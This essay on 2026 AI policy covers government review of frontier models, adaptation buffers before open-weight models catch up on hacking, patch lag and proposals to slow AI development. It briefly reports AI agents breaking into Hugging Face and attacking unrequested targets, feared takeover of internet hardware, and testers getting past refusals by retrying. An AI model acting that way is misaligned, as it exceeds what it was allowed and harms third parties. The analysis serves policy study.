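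The review itself cannot stop a release, because a developer can decline to take part or launch after a bad result. But the order's promise not to create a licence applies only to the review, and Commerce used a separate power against Fable 5. An official who dislikes a test result could presumably ask Commerce to use that power again. Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which sounds much more like licensing than the order does.

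CAISI is weak for a body with this much responsibility. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, a Spanish-language account of Associated Press reporting. It dismissed one director within days of hiring him, his replacement resigned after a few months, and it has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre to report to it informally. This arrangement could bring the centre more money and attention, or let politicians soften its findings.

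The government has also tried to control which other governments can test American models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US agencies have tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. The institute did test Astra before its release, but the policy threatens one of the few sources of evidence independent of both the developer and the US government.

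On 29 September Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. (CAISI has since become CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its full name.) The accord concerns how companies control their models during training and use, while the June review concerns how well a new model can hack. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers:

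- technical controls, including measures to stop models hacking other systems unintentionally;
- a team inside the company that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board.

The accord could catch problems that a test just before release would miss, such as an agent escaping during training. But it is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it. It also has no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, which will make it hard to compare companies' audits.

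### Should officials choose?

The government knows things that companies don't. Intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign hackers are already using and which abilities those hackers lack, which helps in judging how much harm a new model would do. But secret information is hard to check. Commerce gave Anthropic only verbal evidence at first, and the company says the jailbreak it was based on added nothing to what other models could do. Officials may have had a stronger reason, but they did not share one.

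The government is also responsible for services that a developer can easily overlook, and it can direct federal agencies to help them, which a company cannot do. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. This would help the hospitals that Anthropic's first partner list left out. The order also deals with repairs, by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

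Government review has a real advantage because officials earn nothing from a launch, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic judge the safety of products they are about to sell. But the administration has its own reason to favor speed. It wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, and it cut the review to a length that would not delay companies.

The most serious objection is favouritism. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. In March the defence secretary had designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries,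 and the company had sued.

This does not show that Commerce suspended Fable 5 to punish Anthropic. The department was responding to a report from Amazon, it restored access within three weeks, and the government restricted OpenAI as well. Still, the government negotiated with OpenAI, whereas it sent Anthropic an order on a Friday evening. If it published its criteria, outsiders could judge whether the models or politics explain the different treatment. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework, partly for the sake of transparency.

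Early access also gives power to those who have it. The NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones, and under the order it could use a powerful hacking model for a month before any hospital can. It might prefer to keep some of the flaws it finds for its own use. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but the public cannot see those limits. The developers can also use their own models during that time. Everyone else has to rely on the government and the developers to watch each other.

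Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centres already do classified work and do not depend on AI companies for money. She also wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. Her plan would make errors easier to catch, but officials would still make the final decision.

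### A neutral board

In 2021, the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, about large models that people can adapt to many tasks, raised the idea of a neutral board for staged release. With such a board, neither the developer nor a government department would choose the first users alone.

For GPT-5.6, such a board could have made the biggest difference to who took part. It could have published its criteria and admitted university researchers, small software makers or foreign hospitals alongside the partners Washington favoured. It could also have judged the three versions separately and perhaps allowed Terra to be released sooner. And it could have announced in advance what would end the preview, so the public would have known whether the 13 days ended because GPT-5.6 passed or because nobody objected.

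Some of the board's members would have needed security clearances to see the NSA's information, and the board could not then have explained all its reasons. It would also have needed legal authority, because otherwise OpenAI could have ignored a request to wait, and Commerce could have restricted GPT-5.6 after the board had approved it. Neutral members may also be hard to find, since many of the people who understand these models best work for the companies that make them.

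Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Such a law could give a board the authority it lacks, or require Commerce to publish its reasons and let companies appeal. Either would probably have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI in June 2026, because OpenAI at least knew what the government wanted before it launched.

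## Using the delay to strengthen society's defences

Anthropic and Google gave defenders a head start of days or weeks. The rest of society may have longer, because most criminals can't freely use a model like Mythos Preview until somebody publishes an equally good one. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that governments can't extend this delay, or "adaptation buffer", indefinitely and should use it to make society harder to harm.

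### Why restrictions weaken with time

Toner's argument starts from the observation that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Running a model gets easier too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year.

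A government that only wants to know how close AGI is can watch a few companies with enormous data centres. But to stop novices from using AI to hack the power grid, it has to restrict access to a fixed level of AI capability, which more people can reach every year. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

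Toner thinks society should use the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its spread to prepare. In her view, supporters of open-source AI who conclude that nobody should restrict anything are ignoring a danger that is still coming. Against cyberattacks, for example, governments could help power and water companies rework their security, encourage developers to build the newest models' skills into common defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological attacks, they could screen orders for DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Much of this doesn't involve AI. Toner is not an expert in either field and offers these measures only as a sketch.

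Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping their most capable models private and letting open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can make it start sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier, for instance with uplift trials, which compare what people can do with and without a model's help. In early 2025 Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. But an earlier forecast adds useful time only if people act on it, and they can ignore a forecast more easily than a working demonstration.

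Toner does not claim that buffers will be enough. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. People who see AI as a "normal technology" think that is unlikely. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already released much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare. Her argument covers only people misusing AI. Societies have often adapted to dangerous new tools, but they have no experience with machines smarter than people, so she is much less confident that adaptation would prevent an AI takeover.

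### The nonproliferation alternative

Toner was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, who want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists much as they do nuclear material. Their plan has three parts:

- compute security, which means licensing and tracking advanced AI chips, and adding features that disable smuggled ones;
- information security, which means protecting model weights from terrorists and from employees who might leak them;
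- AI security, which means making models refuse dangerous requests while giving vetted users, such as virologists, fuller access.

They would also like countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model with an expert's skill in virology. They consider keeping secrets from a rival superpower implausible.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour restriction because they think attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water systems suffer from "patch lag", sometimes running for years or decades with known flaws, and an attacker needs just one. These flaws may go unfixed because the operator can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version.

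Patch lag is a serious problem for Toner's strategy. If a water company needs ten years to replace its software, a buffer of a few months will not protect it. But restriction would have to last the full ten years to protect the company, which is doubtful because AI keeps getting cheaper. Tracking chips can slow a group that needs a large data centre, but it does little to stop someone who needs only a gaming computer.

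The case for long restrictions is stronger in biology. A pathogen can copy itself, so a single successful attack could be catastrophic. Even a restriction that eventually fails could save many lives if scientists used the time to develop vaccines. But a restriction used this way creates a buffer, which Toner supports.

The two sides agree on more than Toner's title suggests. Both expect terrorists to try to misuse AI, and both want to keep the most dangerous weights private for now. Toner accepts that all three parts of the plan might have a place in a broader strategy, and thinks export controls on chips could limit how many groups can train frontier models. She has also found that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, say they mean a delay of a year or two. The two sides mainly disagree about whether restriction can be the long-term defence or only gives society time to build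 one.

### From capability to harm

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the delay. They define societal adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The idea comes from climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

In their framework, a capability leads to damage through five steps, and people can intervene before each one. Their main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal writes deceptive messages tailored to particular people, in this case employees of an arms manufacturer.

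| Step | What happens | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that can write the messages | Train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Release it in stages and close abusers' accounts |
| Use | The criminal sends messages to the manufacturer's staff | *Avoid:* make staff contact details hard to find; punish offenders |
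| Initial harm | Someone falls for a message and the criminal reaches secret files | *Defend:* train staff, flag suspicious emails, require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies the weapon | *Remedy:* plant false documents among the real ones; discourage experts from working for the buyer |

Only the measures in the last three rows are adaptation. They work whether the criminal uses Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all, and they don't stop anyone from using AI for good purposes. Restricting a model's knowledge of virology, by contrast, may hinder students and scientists as well as terrorists. The disadvantage of adaptation is that many more people have to act. A few developers can take the measures in the first two rows, but every company with secrets has to train its own staff.

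Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which people assess a risk, choose the best responses, put them in place and measure whether they work. The arms manufacturer might learn from a developer's tests that a new model writes unusually convincing messages. It could compare the cost of staff training with the nuisance of requiring approvals, choose training, and send its staff fake phishing emails before and after the course. If just as many people fell for the emails after the course, it would try something else.

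A society is resilient, in their sense, if it can keep going through this cycle. The cycle can be slow even when the danger is well known, as with smoking, where governments took decades to act after its effects were widely understood. Sometimes governments start early. Two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to strengthen infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread.

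### What ends the buffer?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The buffer continued after the release because Anthropic still controls the model. A broad jailbreak could temporarily give attackers much of what they want, but Anthropic could then repair the safeguards or switch the model off, as it did in June.

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how easily people could misuse such models. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by trying again a few times. Kimi K3, also Chinese, helped to develop exploits without any resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

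Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model was less capable.

The buffer for a skill therefore ends when somebody publishes an open-weight model that matches the restricted model at that skill. Theft could also end it, especially if the thief posted the weights online. Bernardi and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama model leaked a week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

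An equally capable open model would help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that open release can strengthen society's defences in ways closed models cannot, but says that it lowers overall risk only if the defences improve faster than the models and attackers' access to them. The delay is useful because it lets defenders start before attackers do.

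### The buffer in numbers

The buffer for Mythos Preview's hacking skills can be counted from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model, or from earlier for anyone who had clearly forecast those skills. Its length depends on how long open-weight models take to catch up.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of general ability. For hacking, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

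Four months from the announcement is 7 August, or 122 days. Seven months is 7 November, or 214 days.

A hospital has to wait for its software supplier to write a patch, and then has to install it. According to Anthropic, maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix the serious open-source flaws that had been patched. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that companies took a median of 43 days to patch critical flaws in 2025. Together, the two delays come to roughly 57 days.

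| Lag of open models | Buffer ends | Latest date to report a flaw and have it patched in time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 11 September 2026 |

With a four-month lag, a typical organisation would be protected only against flaws reported in about the first nine weeks. Even this is optimistic for hospitals, because the 43 days is a median for companies in general and many take longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch before installing it, in case it crashes the system, and that many patches require downtime, which is difficult to arrange on a busy ward. The two weeks also leave out the many flaws that maintainers have yet to patch.

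Training hospital staff may take longer still, and a phishing attack can succeed by fooling just one person. Suppose a hospital trains every employee in computer security once a year, with sessions spread evenly over the year. If it had a new course ready on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the course would reach a third of the staff within four months and 59% within seven.

Both end dates have passed, but it is unclear whether an open model has caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would match the recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its US counterpart, CAISI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

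On 16 October Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, was 6 to 7 months behind. Counting back from that date gives mid-March to mid-April, around the time of the Mythos announcement. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release would give an earlier date and put GLM-5.3 further from Mythos Preview. The real lag may also be longer than these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the buffer would last until about 7 December.

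The buffer seems to be over, though, for the important skill of turning security patches into exploits. In tests that Axios described in June, Mythos Preview studied 18 patches for the Firefox browser and built eight working exploits for the flaws they repaired. On 29 October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had also turned Firefox fixes into exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The tests differ, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview, but attackers can now download a model that does this kind of work.

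Faster exploit-building makes slow patching much more dangerous. Axios quotes a researcher at the security company Dream whose team saw an attacker build a working exploit within nine hours of a flaw's disclosure. Even a well-run organisation can't install patches that quickly. Mythos Preview built eight Windows exploits in 18 hours, whereas Anthropic says a Windows patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed computers, which may not restart to install it until day 11, according to SecurityWeek.

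A hospital that cut its patching time from 43 days to 11 would be safer, but attackers would still be able to exploit flaws before it patched them. It should therefore use much of the buffer for measures that help while a system is unpatched, such as stronger logins, isolated equipment, backups and practice in treating patients without computers. These measures, which Bernardi and colleagues would class as defence and remedy, remain useful when the next model arrives.

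### Measuring readiness

Governments would need to measure readiness at the start and end of a buffer to know whether anyone had used it well. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose assessing a country on three things:

- **Vulnerability** is how exposed the country is to begin with. For cyberattacks, this could include how much it relies on digital services.
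- **Coping capacity** is its ability to respond and recover right after an attack. Indicators include the number of security professionals and how quickly organisations install patches.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures that make attacks less likely or less harmful, such as training new specialists and setting security standards for infrastructure.

A developer could use the results to decide where its model needs stricter safeguards, and a government could use them to decide what to fund.

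The researchers tried the framework on Australia using public data. They found some gaps, including weak medical stockpiles and government bodies that did not meet core cybersecurity requirements. But they gave the country no score, and could not tell whether it was ready, because they had neither a target nor comparable results from other countries. They also found no cybersecurity index that published useful detail, and much of the other information was out of date. Some of the proposed indicators are crude. One would estimate the supply of security professionals from the number of users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, but most programmers aren't security specialists.

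In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software. Their version measures how a company's decisions affect everyone else's readiness for AI, rather than how ready a country is. Its 16 indicators include how much agents may do without approval, how quickly someone can stop them, and whether the company repairs the harm they cause.

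They tested these on 21 public documents from Microsoft. Microsoft covered the indicators best where they matched its commercial interests, such as selling security products. It was weaker on commitments that could cost it money, including emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed and public reporting of incidents. The documents show what Microsoft discloses, so it may do more or less than it says.

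Both trials show that researchers can fill in the frameworks from public information, though with considerable gaps. Neither shows that the indicators predict how well a country or company would withstand an attack. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as provisional. Simons and colleagues leave to future work whether two people reading the same documents would reach the same ratings, and whether companies with better coverage have fewer or milder incidents. A good test would be to rate a group of hospitals, run the same simulated attack on each, and see whether the highly rated ones recovered faster.

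For now, simple measures of readiness are probably more useful than a combined score. The median time to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 in 2025, according to Verizon figures reported by Axios. By that measure, companies were becoming less ready even before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### Who would do the work?

The people who have to prepare during a buffer mostly don't decide how long it lasts. A developer can publish a model's weights whenever it likes, while a hospital cannot force its supplier to write a patch and may not be able to afford another security specialist. In The Next Web, Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, observes that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

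Simons and colleagues raise a related objection to the idea of resilience. If companies present AI's arrival as inevitable, they can leave everyone else to adjust and avoid responsibility for what they release. Their Microsoft study offers some support, since the company's guidance on recommended uses shifts responsibility for safe deployment to customers. They also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which argues that organisations tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are spread across society. A hospital that tests a patch, for instance, bears the whole cost but helps every other hospital with the same equipment.

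Toner sees an advantage in spreading the work widely, because local governments, companies and individuals can all begin without waiting for an international treaty. This is true of measures an organisation can take alone, such as stronger logins. But her larger proposals, such as a national programme to help infrastructure companies, need a government to pay for them and perhaps to compel reluctant organisations to take part. Bernardi and colleagues call for funding from governments, philanthropists and private companies, but do not say who should be obliged to pay. They also recognise that many institutions lack the capacity to adapt quickly.

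The objection is a good reason to doubt that a buffer will help by itself, but less of a reason to prefer indefinite restriction, because a poor hospital that can't prepare during the buffer will be just as exposed when the restriction fails. *Beyond the Binary* treats preparation as an addition to regulating advanced AI, and regulation could give the hospital some of the power it lacks. For example, a government could require medical suppliers to patch serious flaws within a fixed time, and could make AI developers pay for part of the work.

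A hospital would also have to watch for the open models that would end the delay. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review did not cover these models, so a hospital could not rely on that review for warning that time was running out.

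## Will adoption be slow by itself, or must development slow down?

Hospitals can take years to replace old software, and legislatures can take years to pass a law. Whether these delays are a reason to slow AI development depends partly on how quickly AI changes life outside the companies that build it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most of that change to take decades and want governments to prepare for it through ordinary policy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the dangers are growing faster than anyone can prepare for them and wants developers to slow down.

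### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people will adopt gradually. They reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. A normal technology can still be important, since they also apply the term to electricity and the internet.

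*AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to society into stages that move at different speeds. The examples here come from slides of the same title that the World Bank has published.

| Stage | What happens | Narayanan's example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn them into products | An AI code editor |
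| Early adoption | People start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps |
| Adaptation | People and organisations change what they do | Extreme personalisation |

A laboratory can improve its model in months. Somebody then has to build a working product, and a model's test scores do not show whether products built on it will be useful. A firm that buys the product has to reorganise its work, and in fields such as medicine it also has to satisfy safety regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the history of electric power, in which factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and the jobs inside them.

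If AI follows this pattern, nobody needs to slow it down for the sake of workers and employers, because the last two stages will slow it anyway. The eventual change could still be large. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting that AI will raise productivity much, told *AI & Tech Brief* that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade (Guggenheim, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse. Criminals do not have to wait for a regulator's approval or for an organisation to restructure. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how resilient the targets are. They therefore want governments to invest in resilience.

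### When is government intervention extraordinary?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers did not foresee, which could justify the government in stopping companies from selling them. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it

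- restricts people because of a harm that somebody expects, not one that has occurred;
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals might misuse;
- bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release fairly ordinary and think it could give defenders useful time. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 in June would be much less ordinary. Officials acted on an expected harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and the department used export law within days without publishing its reasons.

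Kapoor and Narayanan worry that such powers grow. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They also mention a contrasting case, in which the country accepted much more FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

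Their second precedent is fuzzers, programs that test software automatically and have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited most because they have better access to their own systems. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because models like Mythos Preview can both find a flaw and write a working attack, and because defenders in Project Glasswing had the better tool first and still fell behind on repairs.

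Kapoor and Narayanan would probably answer that governments should pay for more repairs. They want security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and rewards for people who report flaws in software that technology companies do not own. But they concede that the US government is bad at this. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the president can restrict a company acting alone. They warn that without investment in resilience, events may force policymakers into harsher and less effective measures. A reader who expects the government to stay slow could take that as a reason to want more time.

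### Preparation that cannot wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask what would happen if AI systems that do research compressed a century of technological progress into a decade or less. People and institutions would have to make one difficult decision after another about new weapons and new ways of seizing power, while still deliberating at roughly their present speed.

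MacAskill and Moorhouse accept leaving some of those decisions to the AI systems of the time, which would presumably give better advice than anyone can now. But they argue that other problems will arrive before the good advice does, or will be much harder to solve by then. For example, countries might agree today on how to share the resources of outer space because none of them knows who will get there first, but a country about to claim those resources would have far less reason to sign. Likewise, it is easier to write rules against using AI to take over a government before somebody has done it.

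This argument supports starting early, and it supports slowing AI only if an early start will not be enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei doubted that institutions could keep up. He compared them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

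On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with more than 1,200 signatures. They wanted Washington to support international work on technical and political means of deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They did not say that anyone should use those means yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Much like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he argued that if nobody prepares the means of coordination in advance, it will be too late to do so when they are needed.

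In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, find three claims implicit in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would be seriously dangerous, and the option of slowing down is a good response. They are uncertain about these claims, so they recommend steps with little downside if the danger proves exaggerated. They think that with enough preparation, AI might even progress faster and spread more widely than it does now.

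### What the extra year or two is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should start slowing down immediately, for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

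His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety practices and report incidents. Amodei's model is the supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
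3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and to verify them.

Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants developers to use the time to run their operations more carefully, align models better with human values, understand what happens inside them, and test them for longer. He added that the public needs time to deliberate about how society uses AI. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive or attack anyone effectively, and studying those dangers then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

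Sam Altman described a different use for the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying in July that developers might have to pace AI "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. Hardening society would require repairs, training and new laws, most of which AI companies cannot carry out, whereas the work on Amodei's list happens mainly inside those companies. An extra year could therefore meet Amodei's goals, with researchers able to catch a deceptive model they would once have missed, but leave a water company no better protected unless somebody paid it to prepare.

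Gaining even one year would take a large slowdown. Suppose the critical level is the internet-wide swarm that Amodei feared. If it is 12 months away at the present speed, developers would have to work at half that speed to gain a year. If it is 6 months away, they would have to work at a third of it. Gaining two years would mean working at a third of the present speed in the first case and a fifth in the second. Amodei also wrote that progress would still seem fast, which is plausible only because he thinks the present speed is extraordinary.

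### The evidence from 2026

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in 2026, more than twice as many as in April 2025. When the Census Bureau asked US firms the same question eight months apart, the share that said they used AI rose from about 18% to 22%. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use AI, though adoption seldom grows at a constant rate.

These figures measure different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe on Sunday counts as a weekly user. A firm can answer yes whether one employee drafts letters with a chatbot or it has rebuilt its whole accounts department around AI. The firm figure could therefore jump without much changing inside firms, or stay flat while a few large ones reorganised completely. Most of the use these figures count is early adoption in Narayanan's stages. Measuring adaptation would require asking which jobs, procedures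 and responsibilities had changed, and whether the results were better.

Software development is the best test so far of what happens after people adopt AI fully. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan observed that many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software somewhat faster, but still need engineers, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He sees this as a warning against assuming that automating tasks automates the whole process.

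Capabilities advanced much faster over a similar period. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was just over five hours. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR's figure for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, was at least 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure.

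The normal technology account has predicted adoption well so far. The slow rise among firms fits the case for slowing development equally well, since that case assumes that institutions are slow. The accounts disagree about whether something dangerous can happen before most institutions have changed. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence on that question than the Census figures, because the agents that broke in were running inside OpenAI and no outside firm had to adopt them first.

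### When the developer is also the user

AI research also avoids most of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A laboratory invents the model, builds the tools around it and uses them first, so it can go through all four stages without having to sell anything or wait for a regulator. If AI speeds up AI research, slow adoption elsewhere will do little to hold that research back.

In November METR published a study of Anthropic based on extensive access to the company. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, quotes the main finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Days before the study was published,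 Anthropic had warned prospective shareholders that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because METR used Anthropic's private index of capability and Anthropic removed data from the public report. Some critics think the company's fast-growing spending on computers explains its progress, although METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If METR is right, halving Anthropic's speed would only return it to its pace of 2024 and 2025.

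Acceleration also need not become self-sustaining. The futurist Ramez Naam made the most detailed case for this before METR's study appeared. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Each advance makes the next one harder to find and requires more computing power and money. On his figures, a laboratory's own models would speed up its work, but it would still depend on people and new data centres. He admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

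Narayanan expects people to remain the bottleneck for another reason. A laboratory can hand over to AI any task it understands well enough to specify, but somebody still has to do the poorly defined work between the tasks. He thinks this bottleneck is worth protecting because it gives people chances to notice problems and intervene. But even without an intelligence explosion, a weak feedback loop could be dangerous if it brought models to the level Amodei fears before anyone could reliably control them.

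### Can one company slow down alone?

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Two laboratories might both prefer that both slow down, but each gains customers and investors by continuing, whatever its rival does, so both continue. A promise to slow down changes little unless the rival can check it, which is why Amodei put the evaluators first.

Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier development and promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Elon Musk endorsed the plan but doubted that research would slow. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he suggested companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give defenders time, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.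 According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

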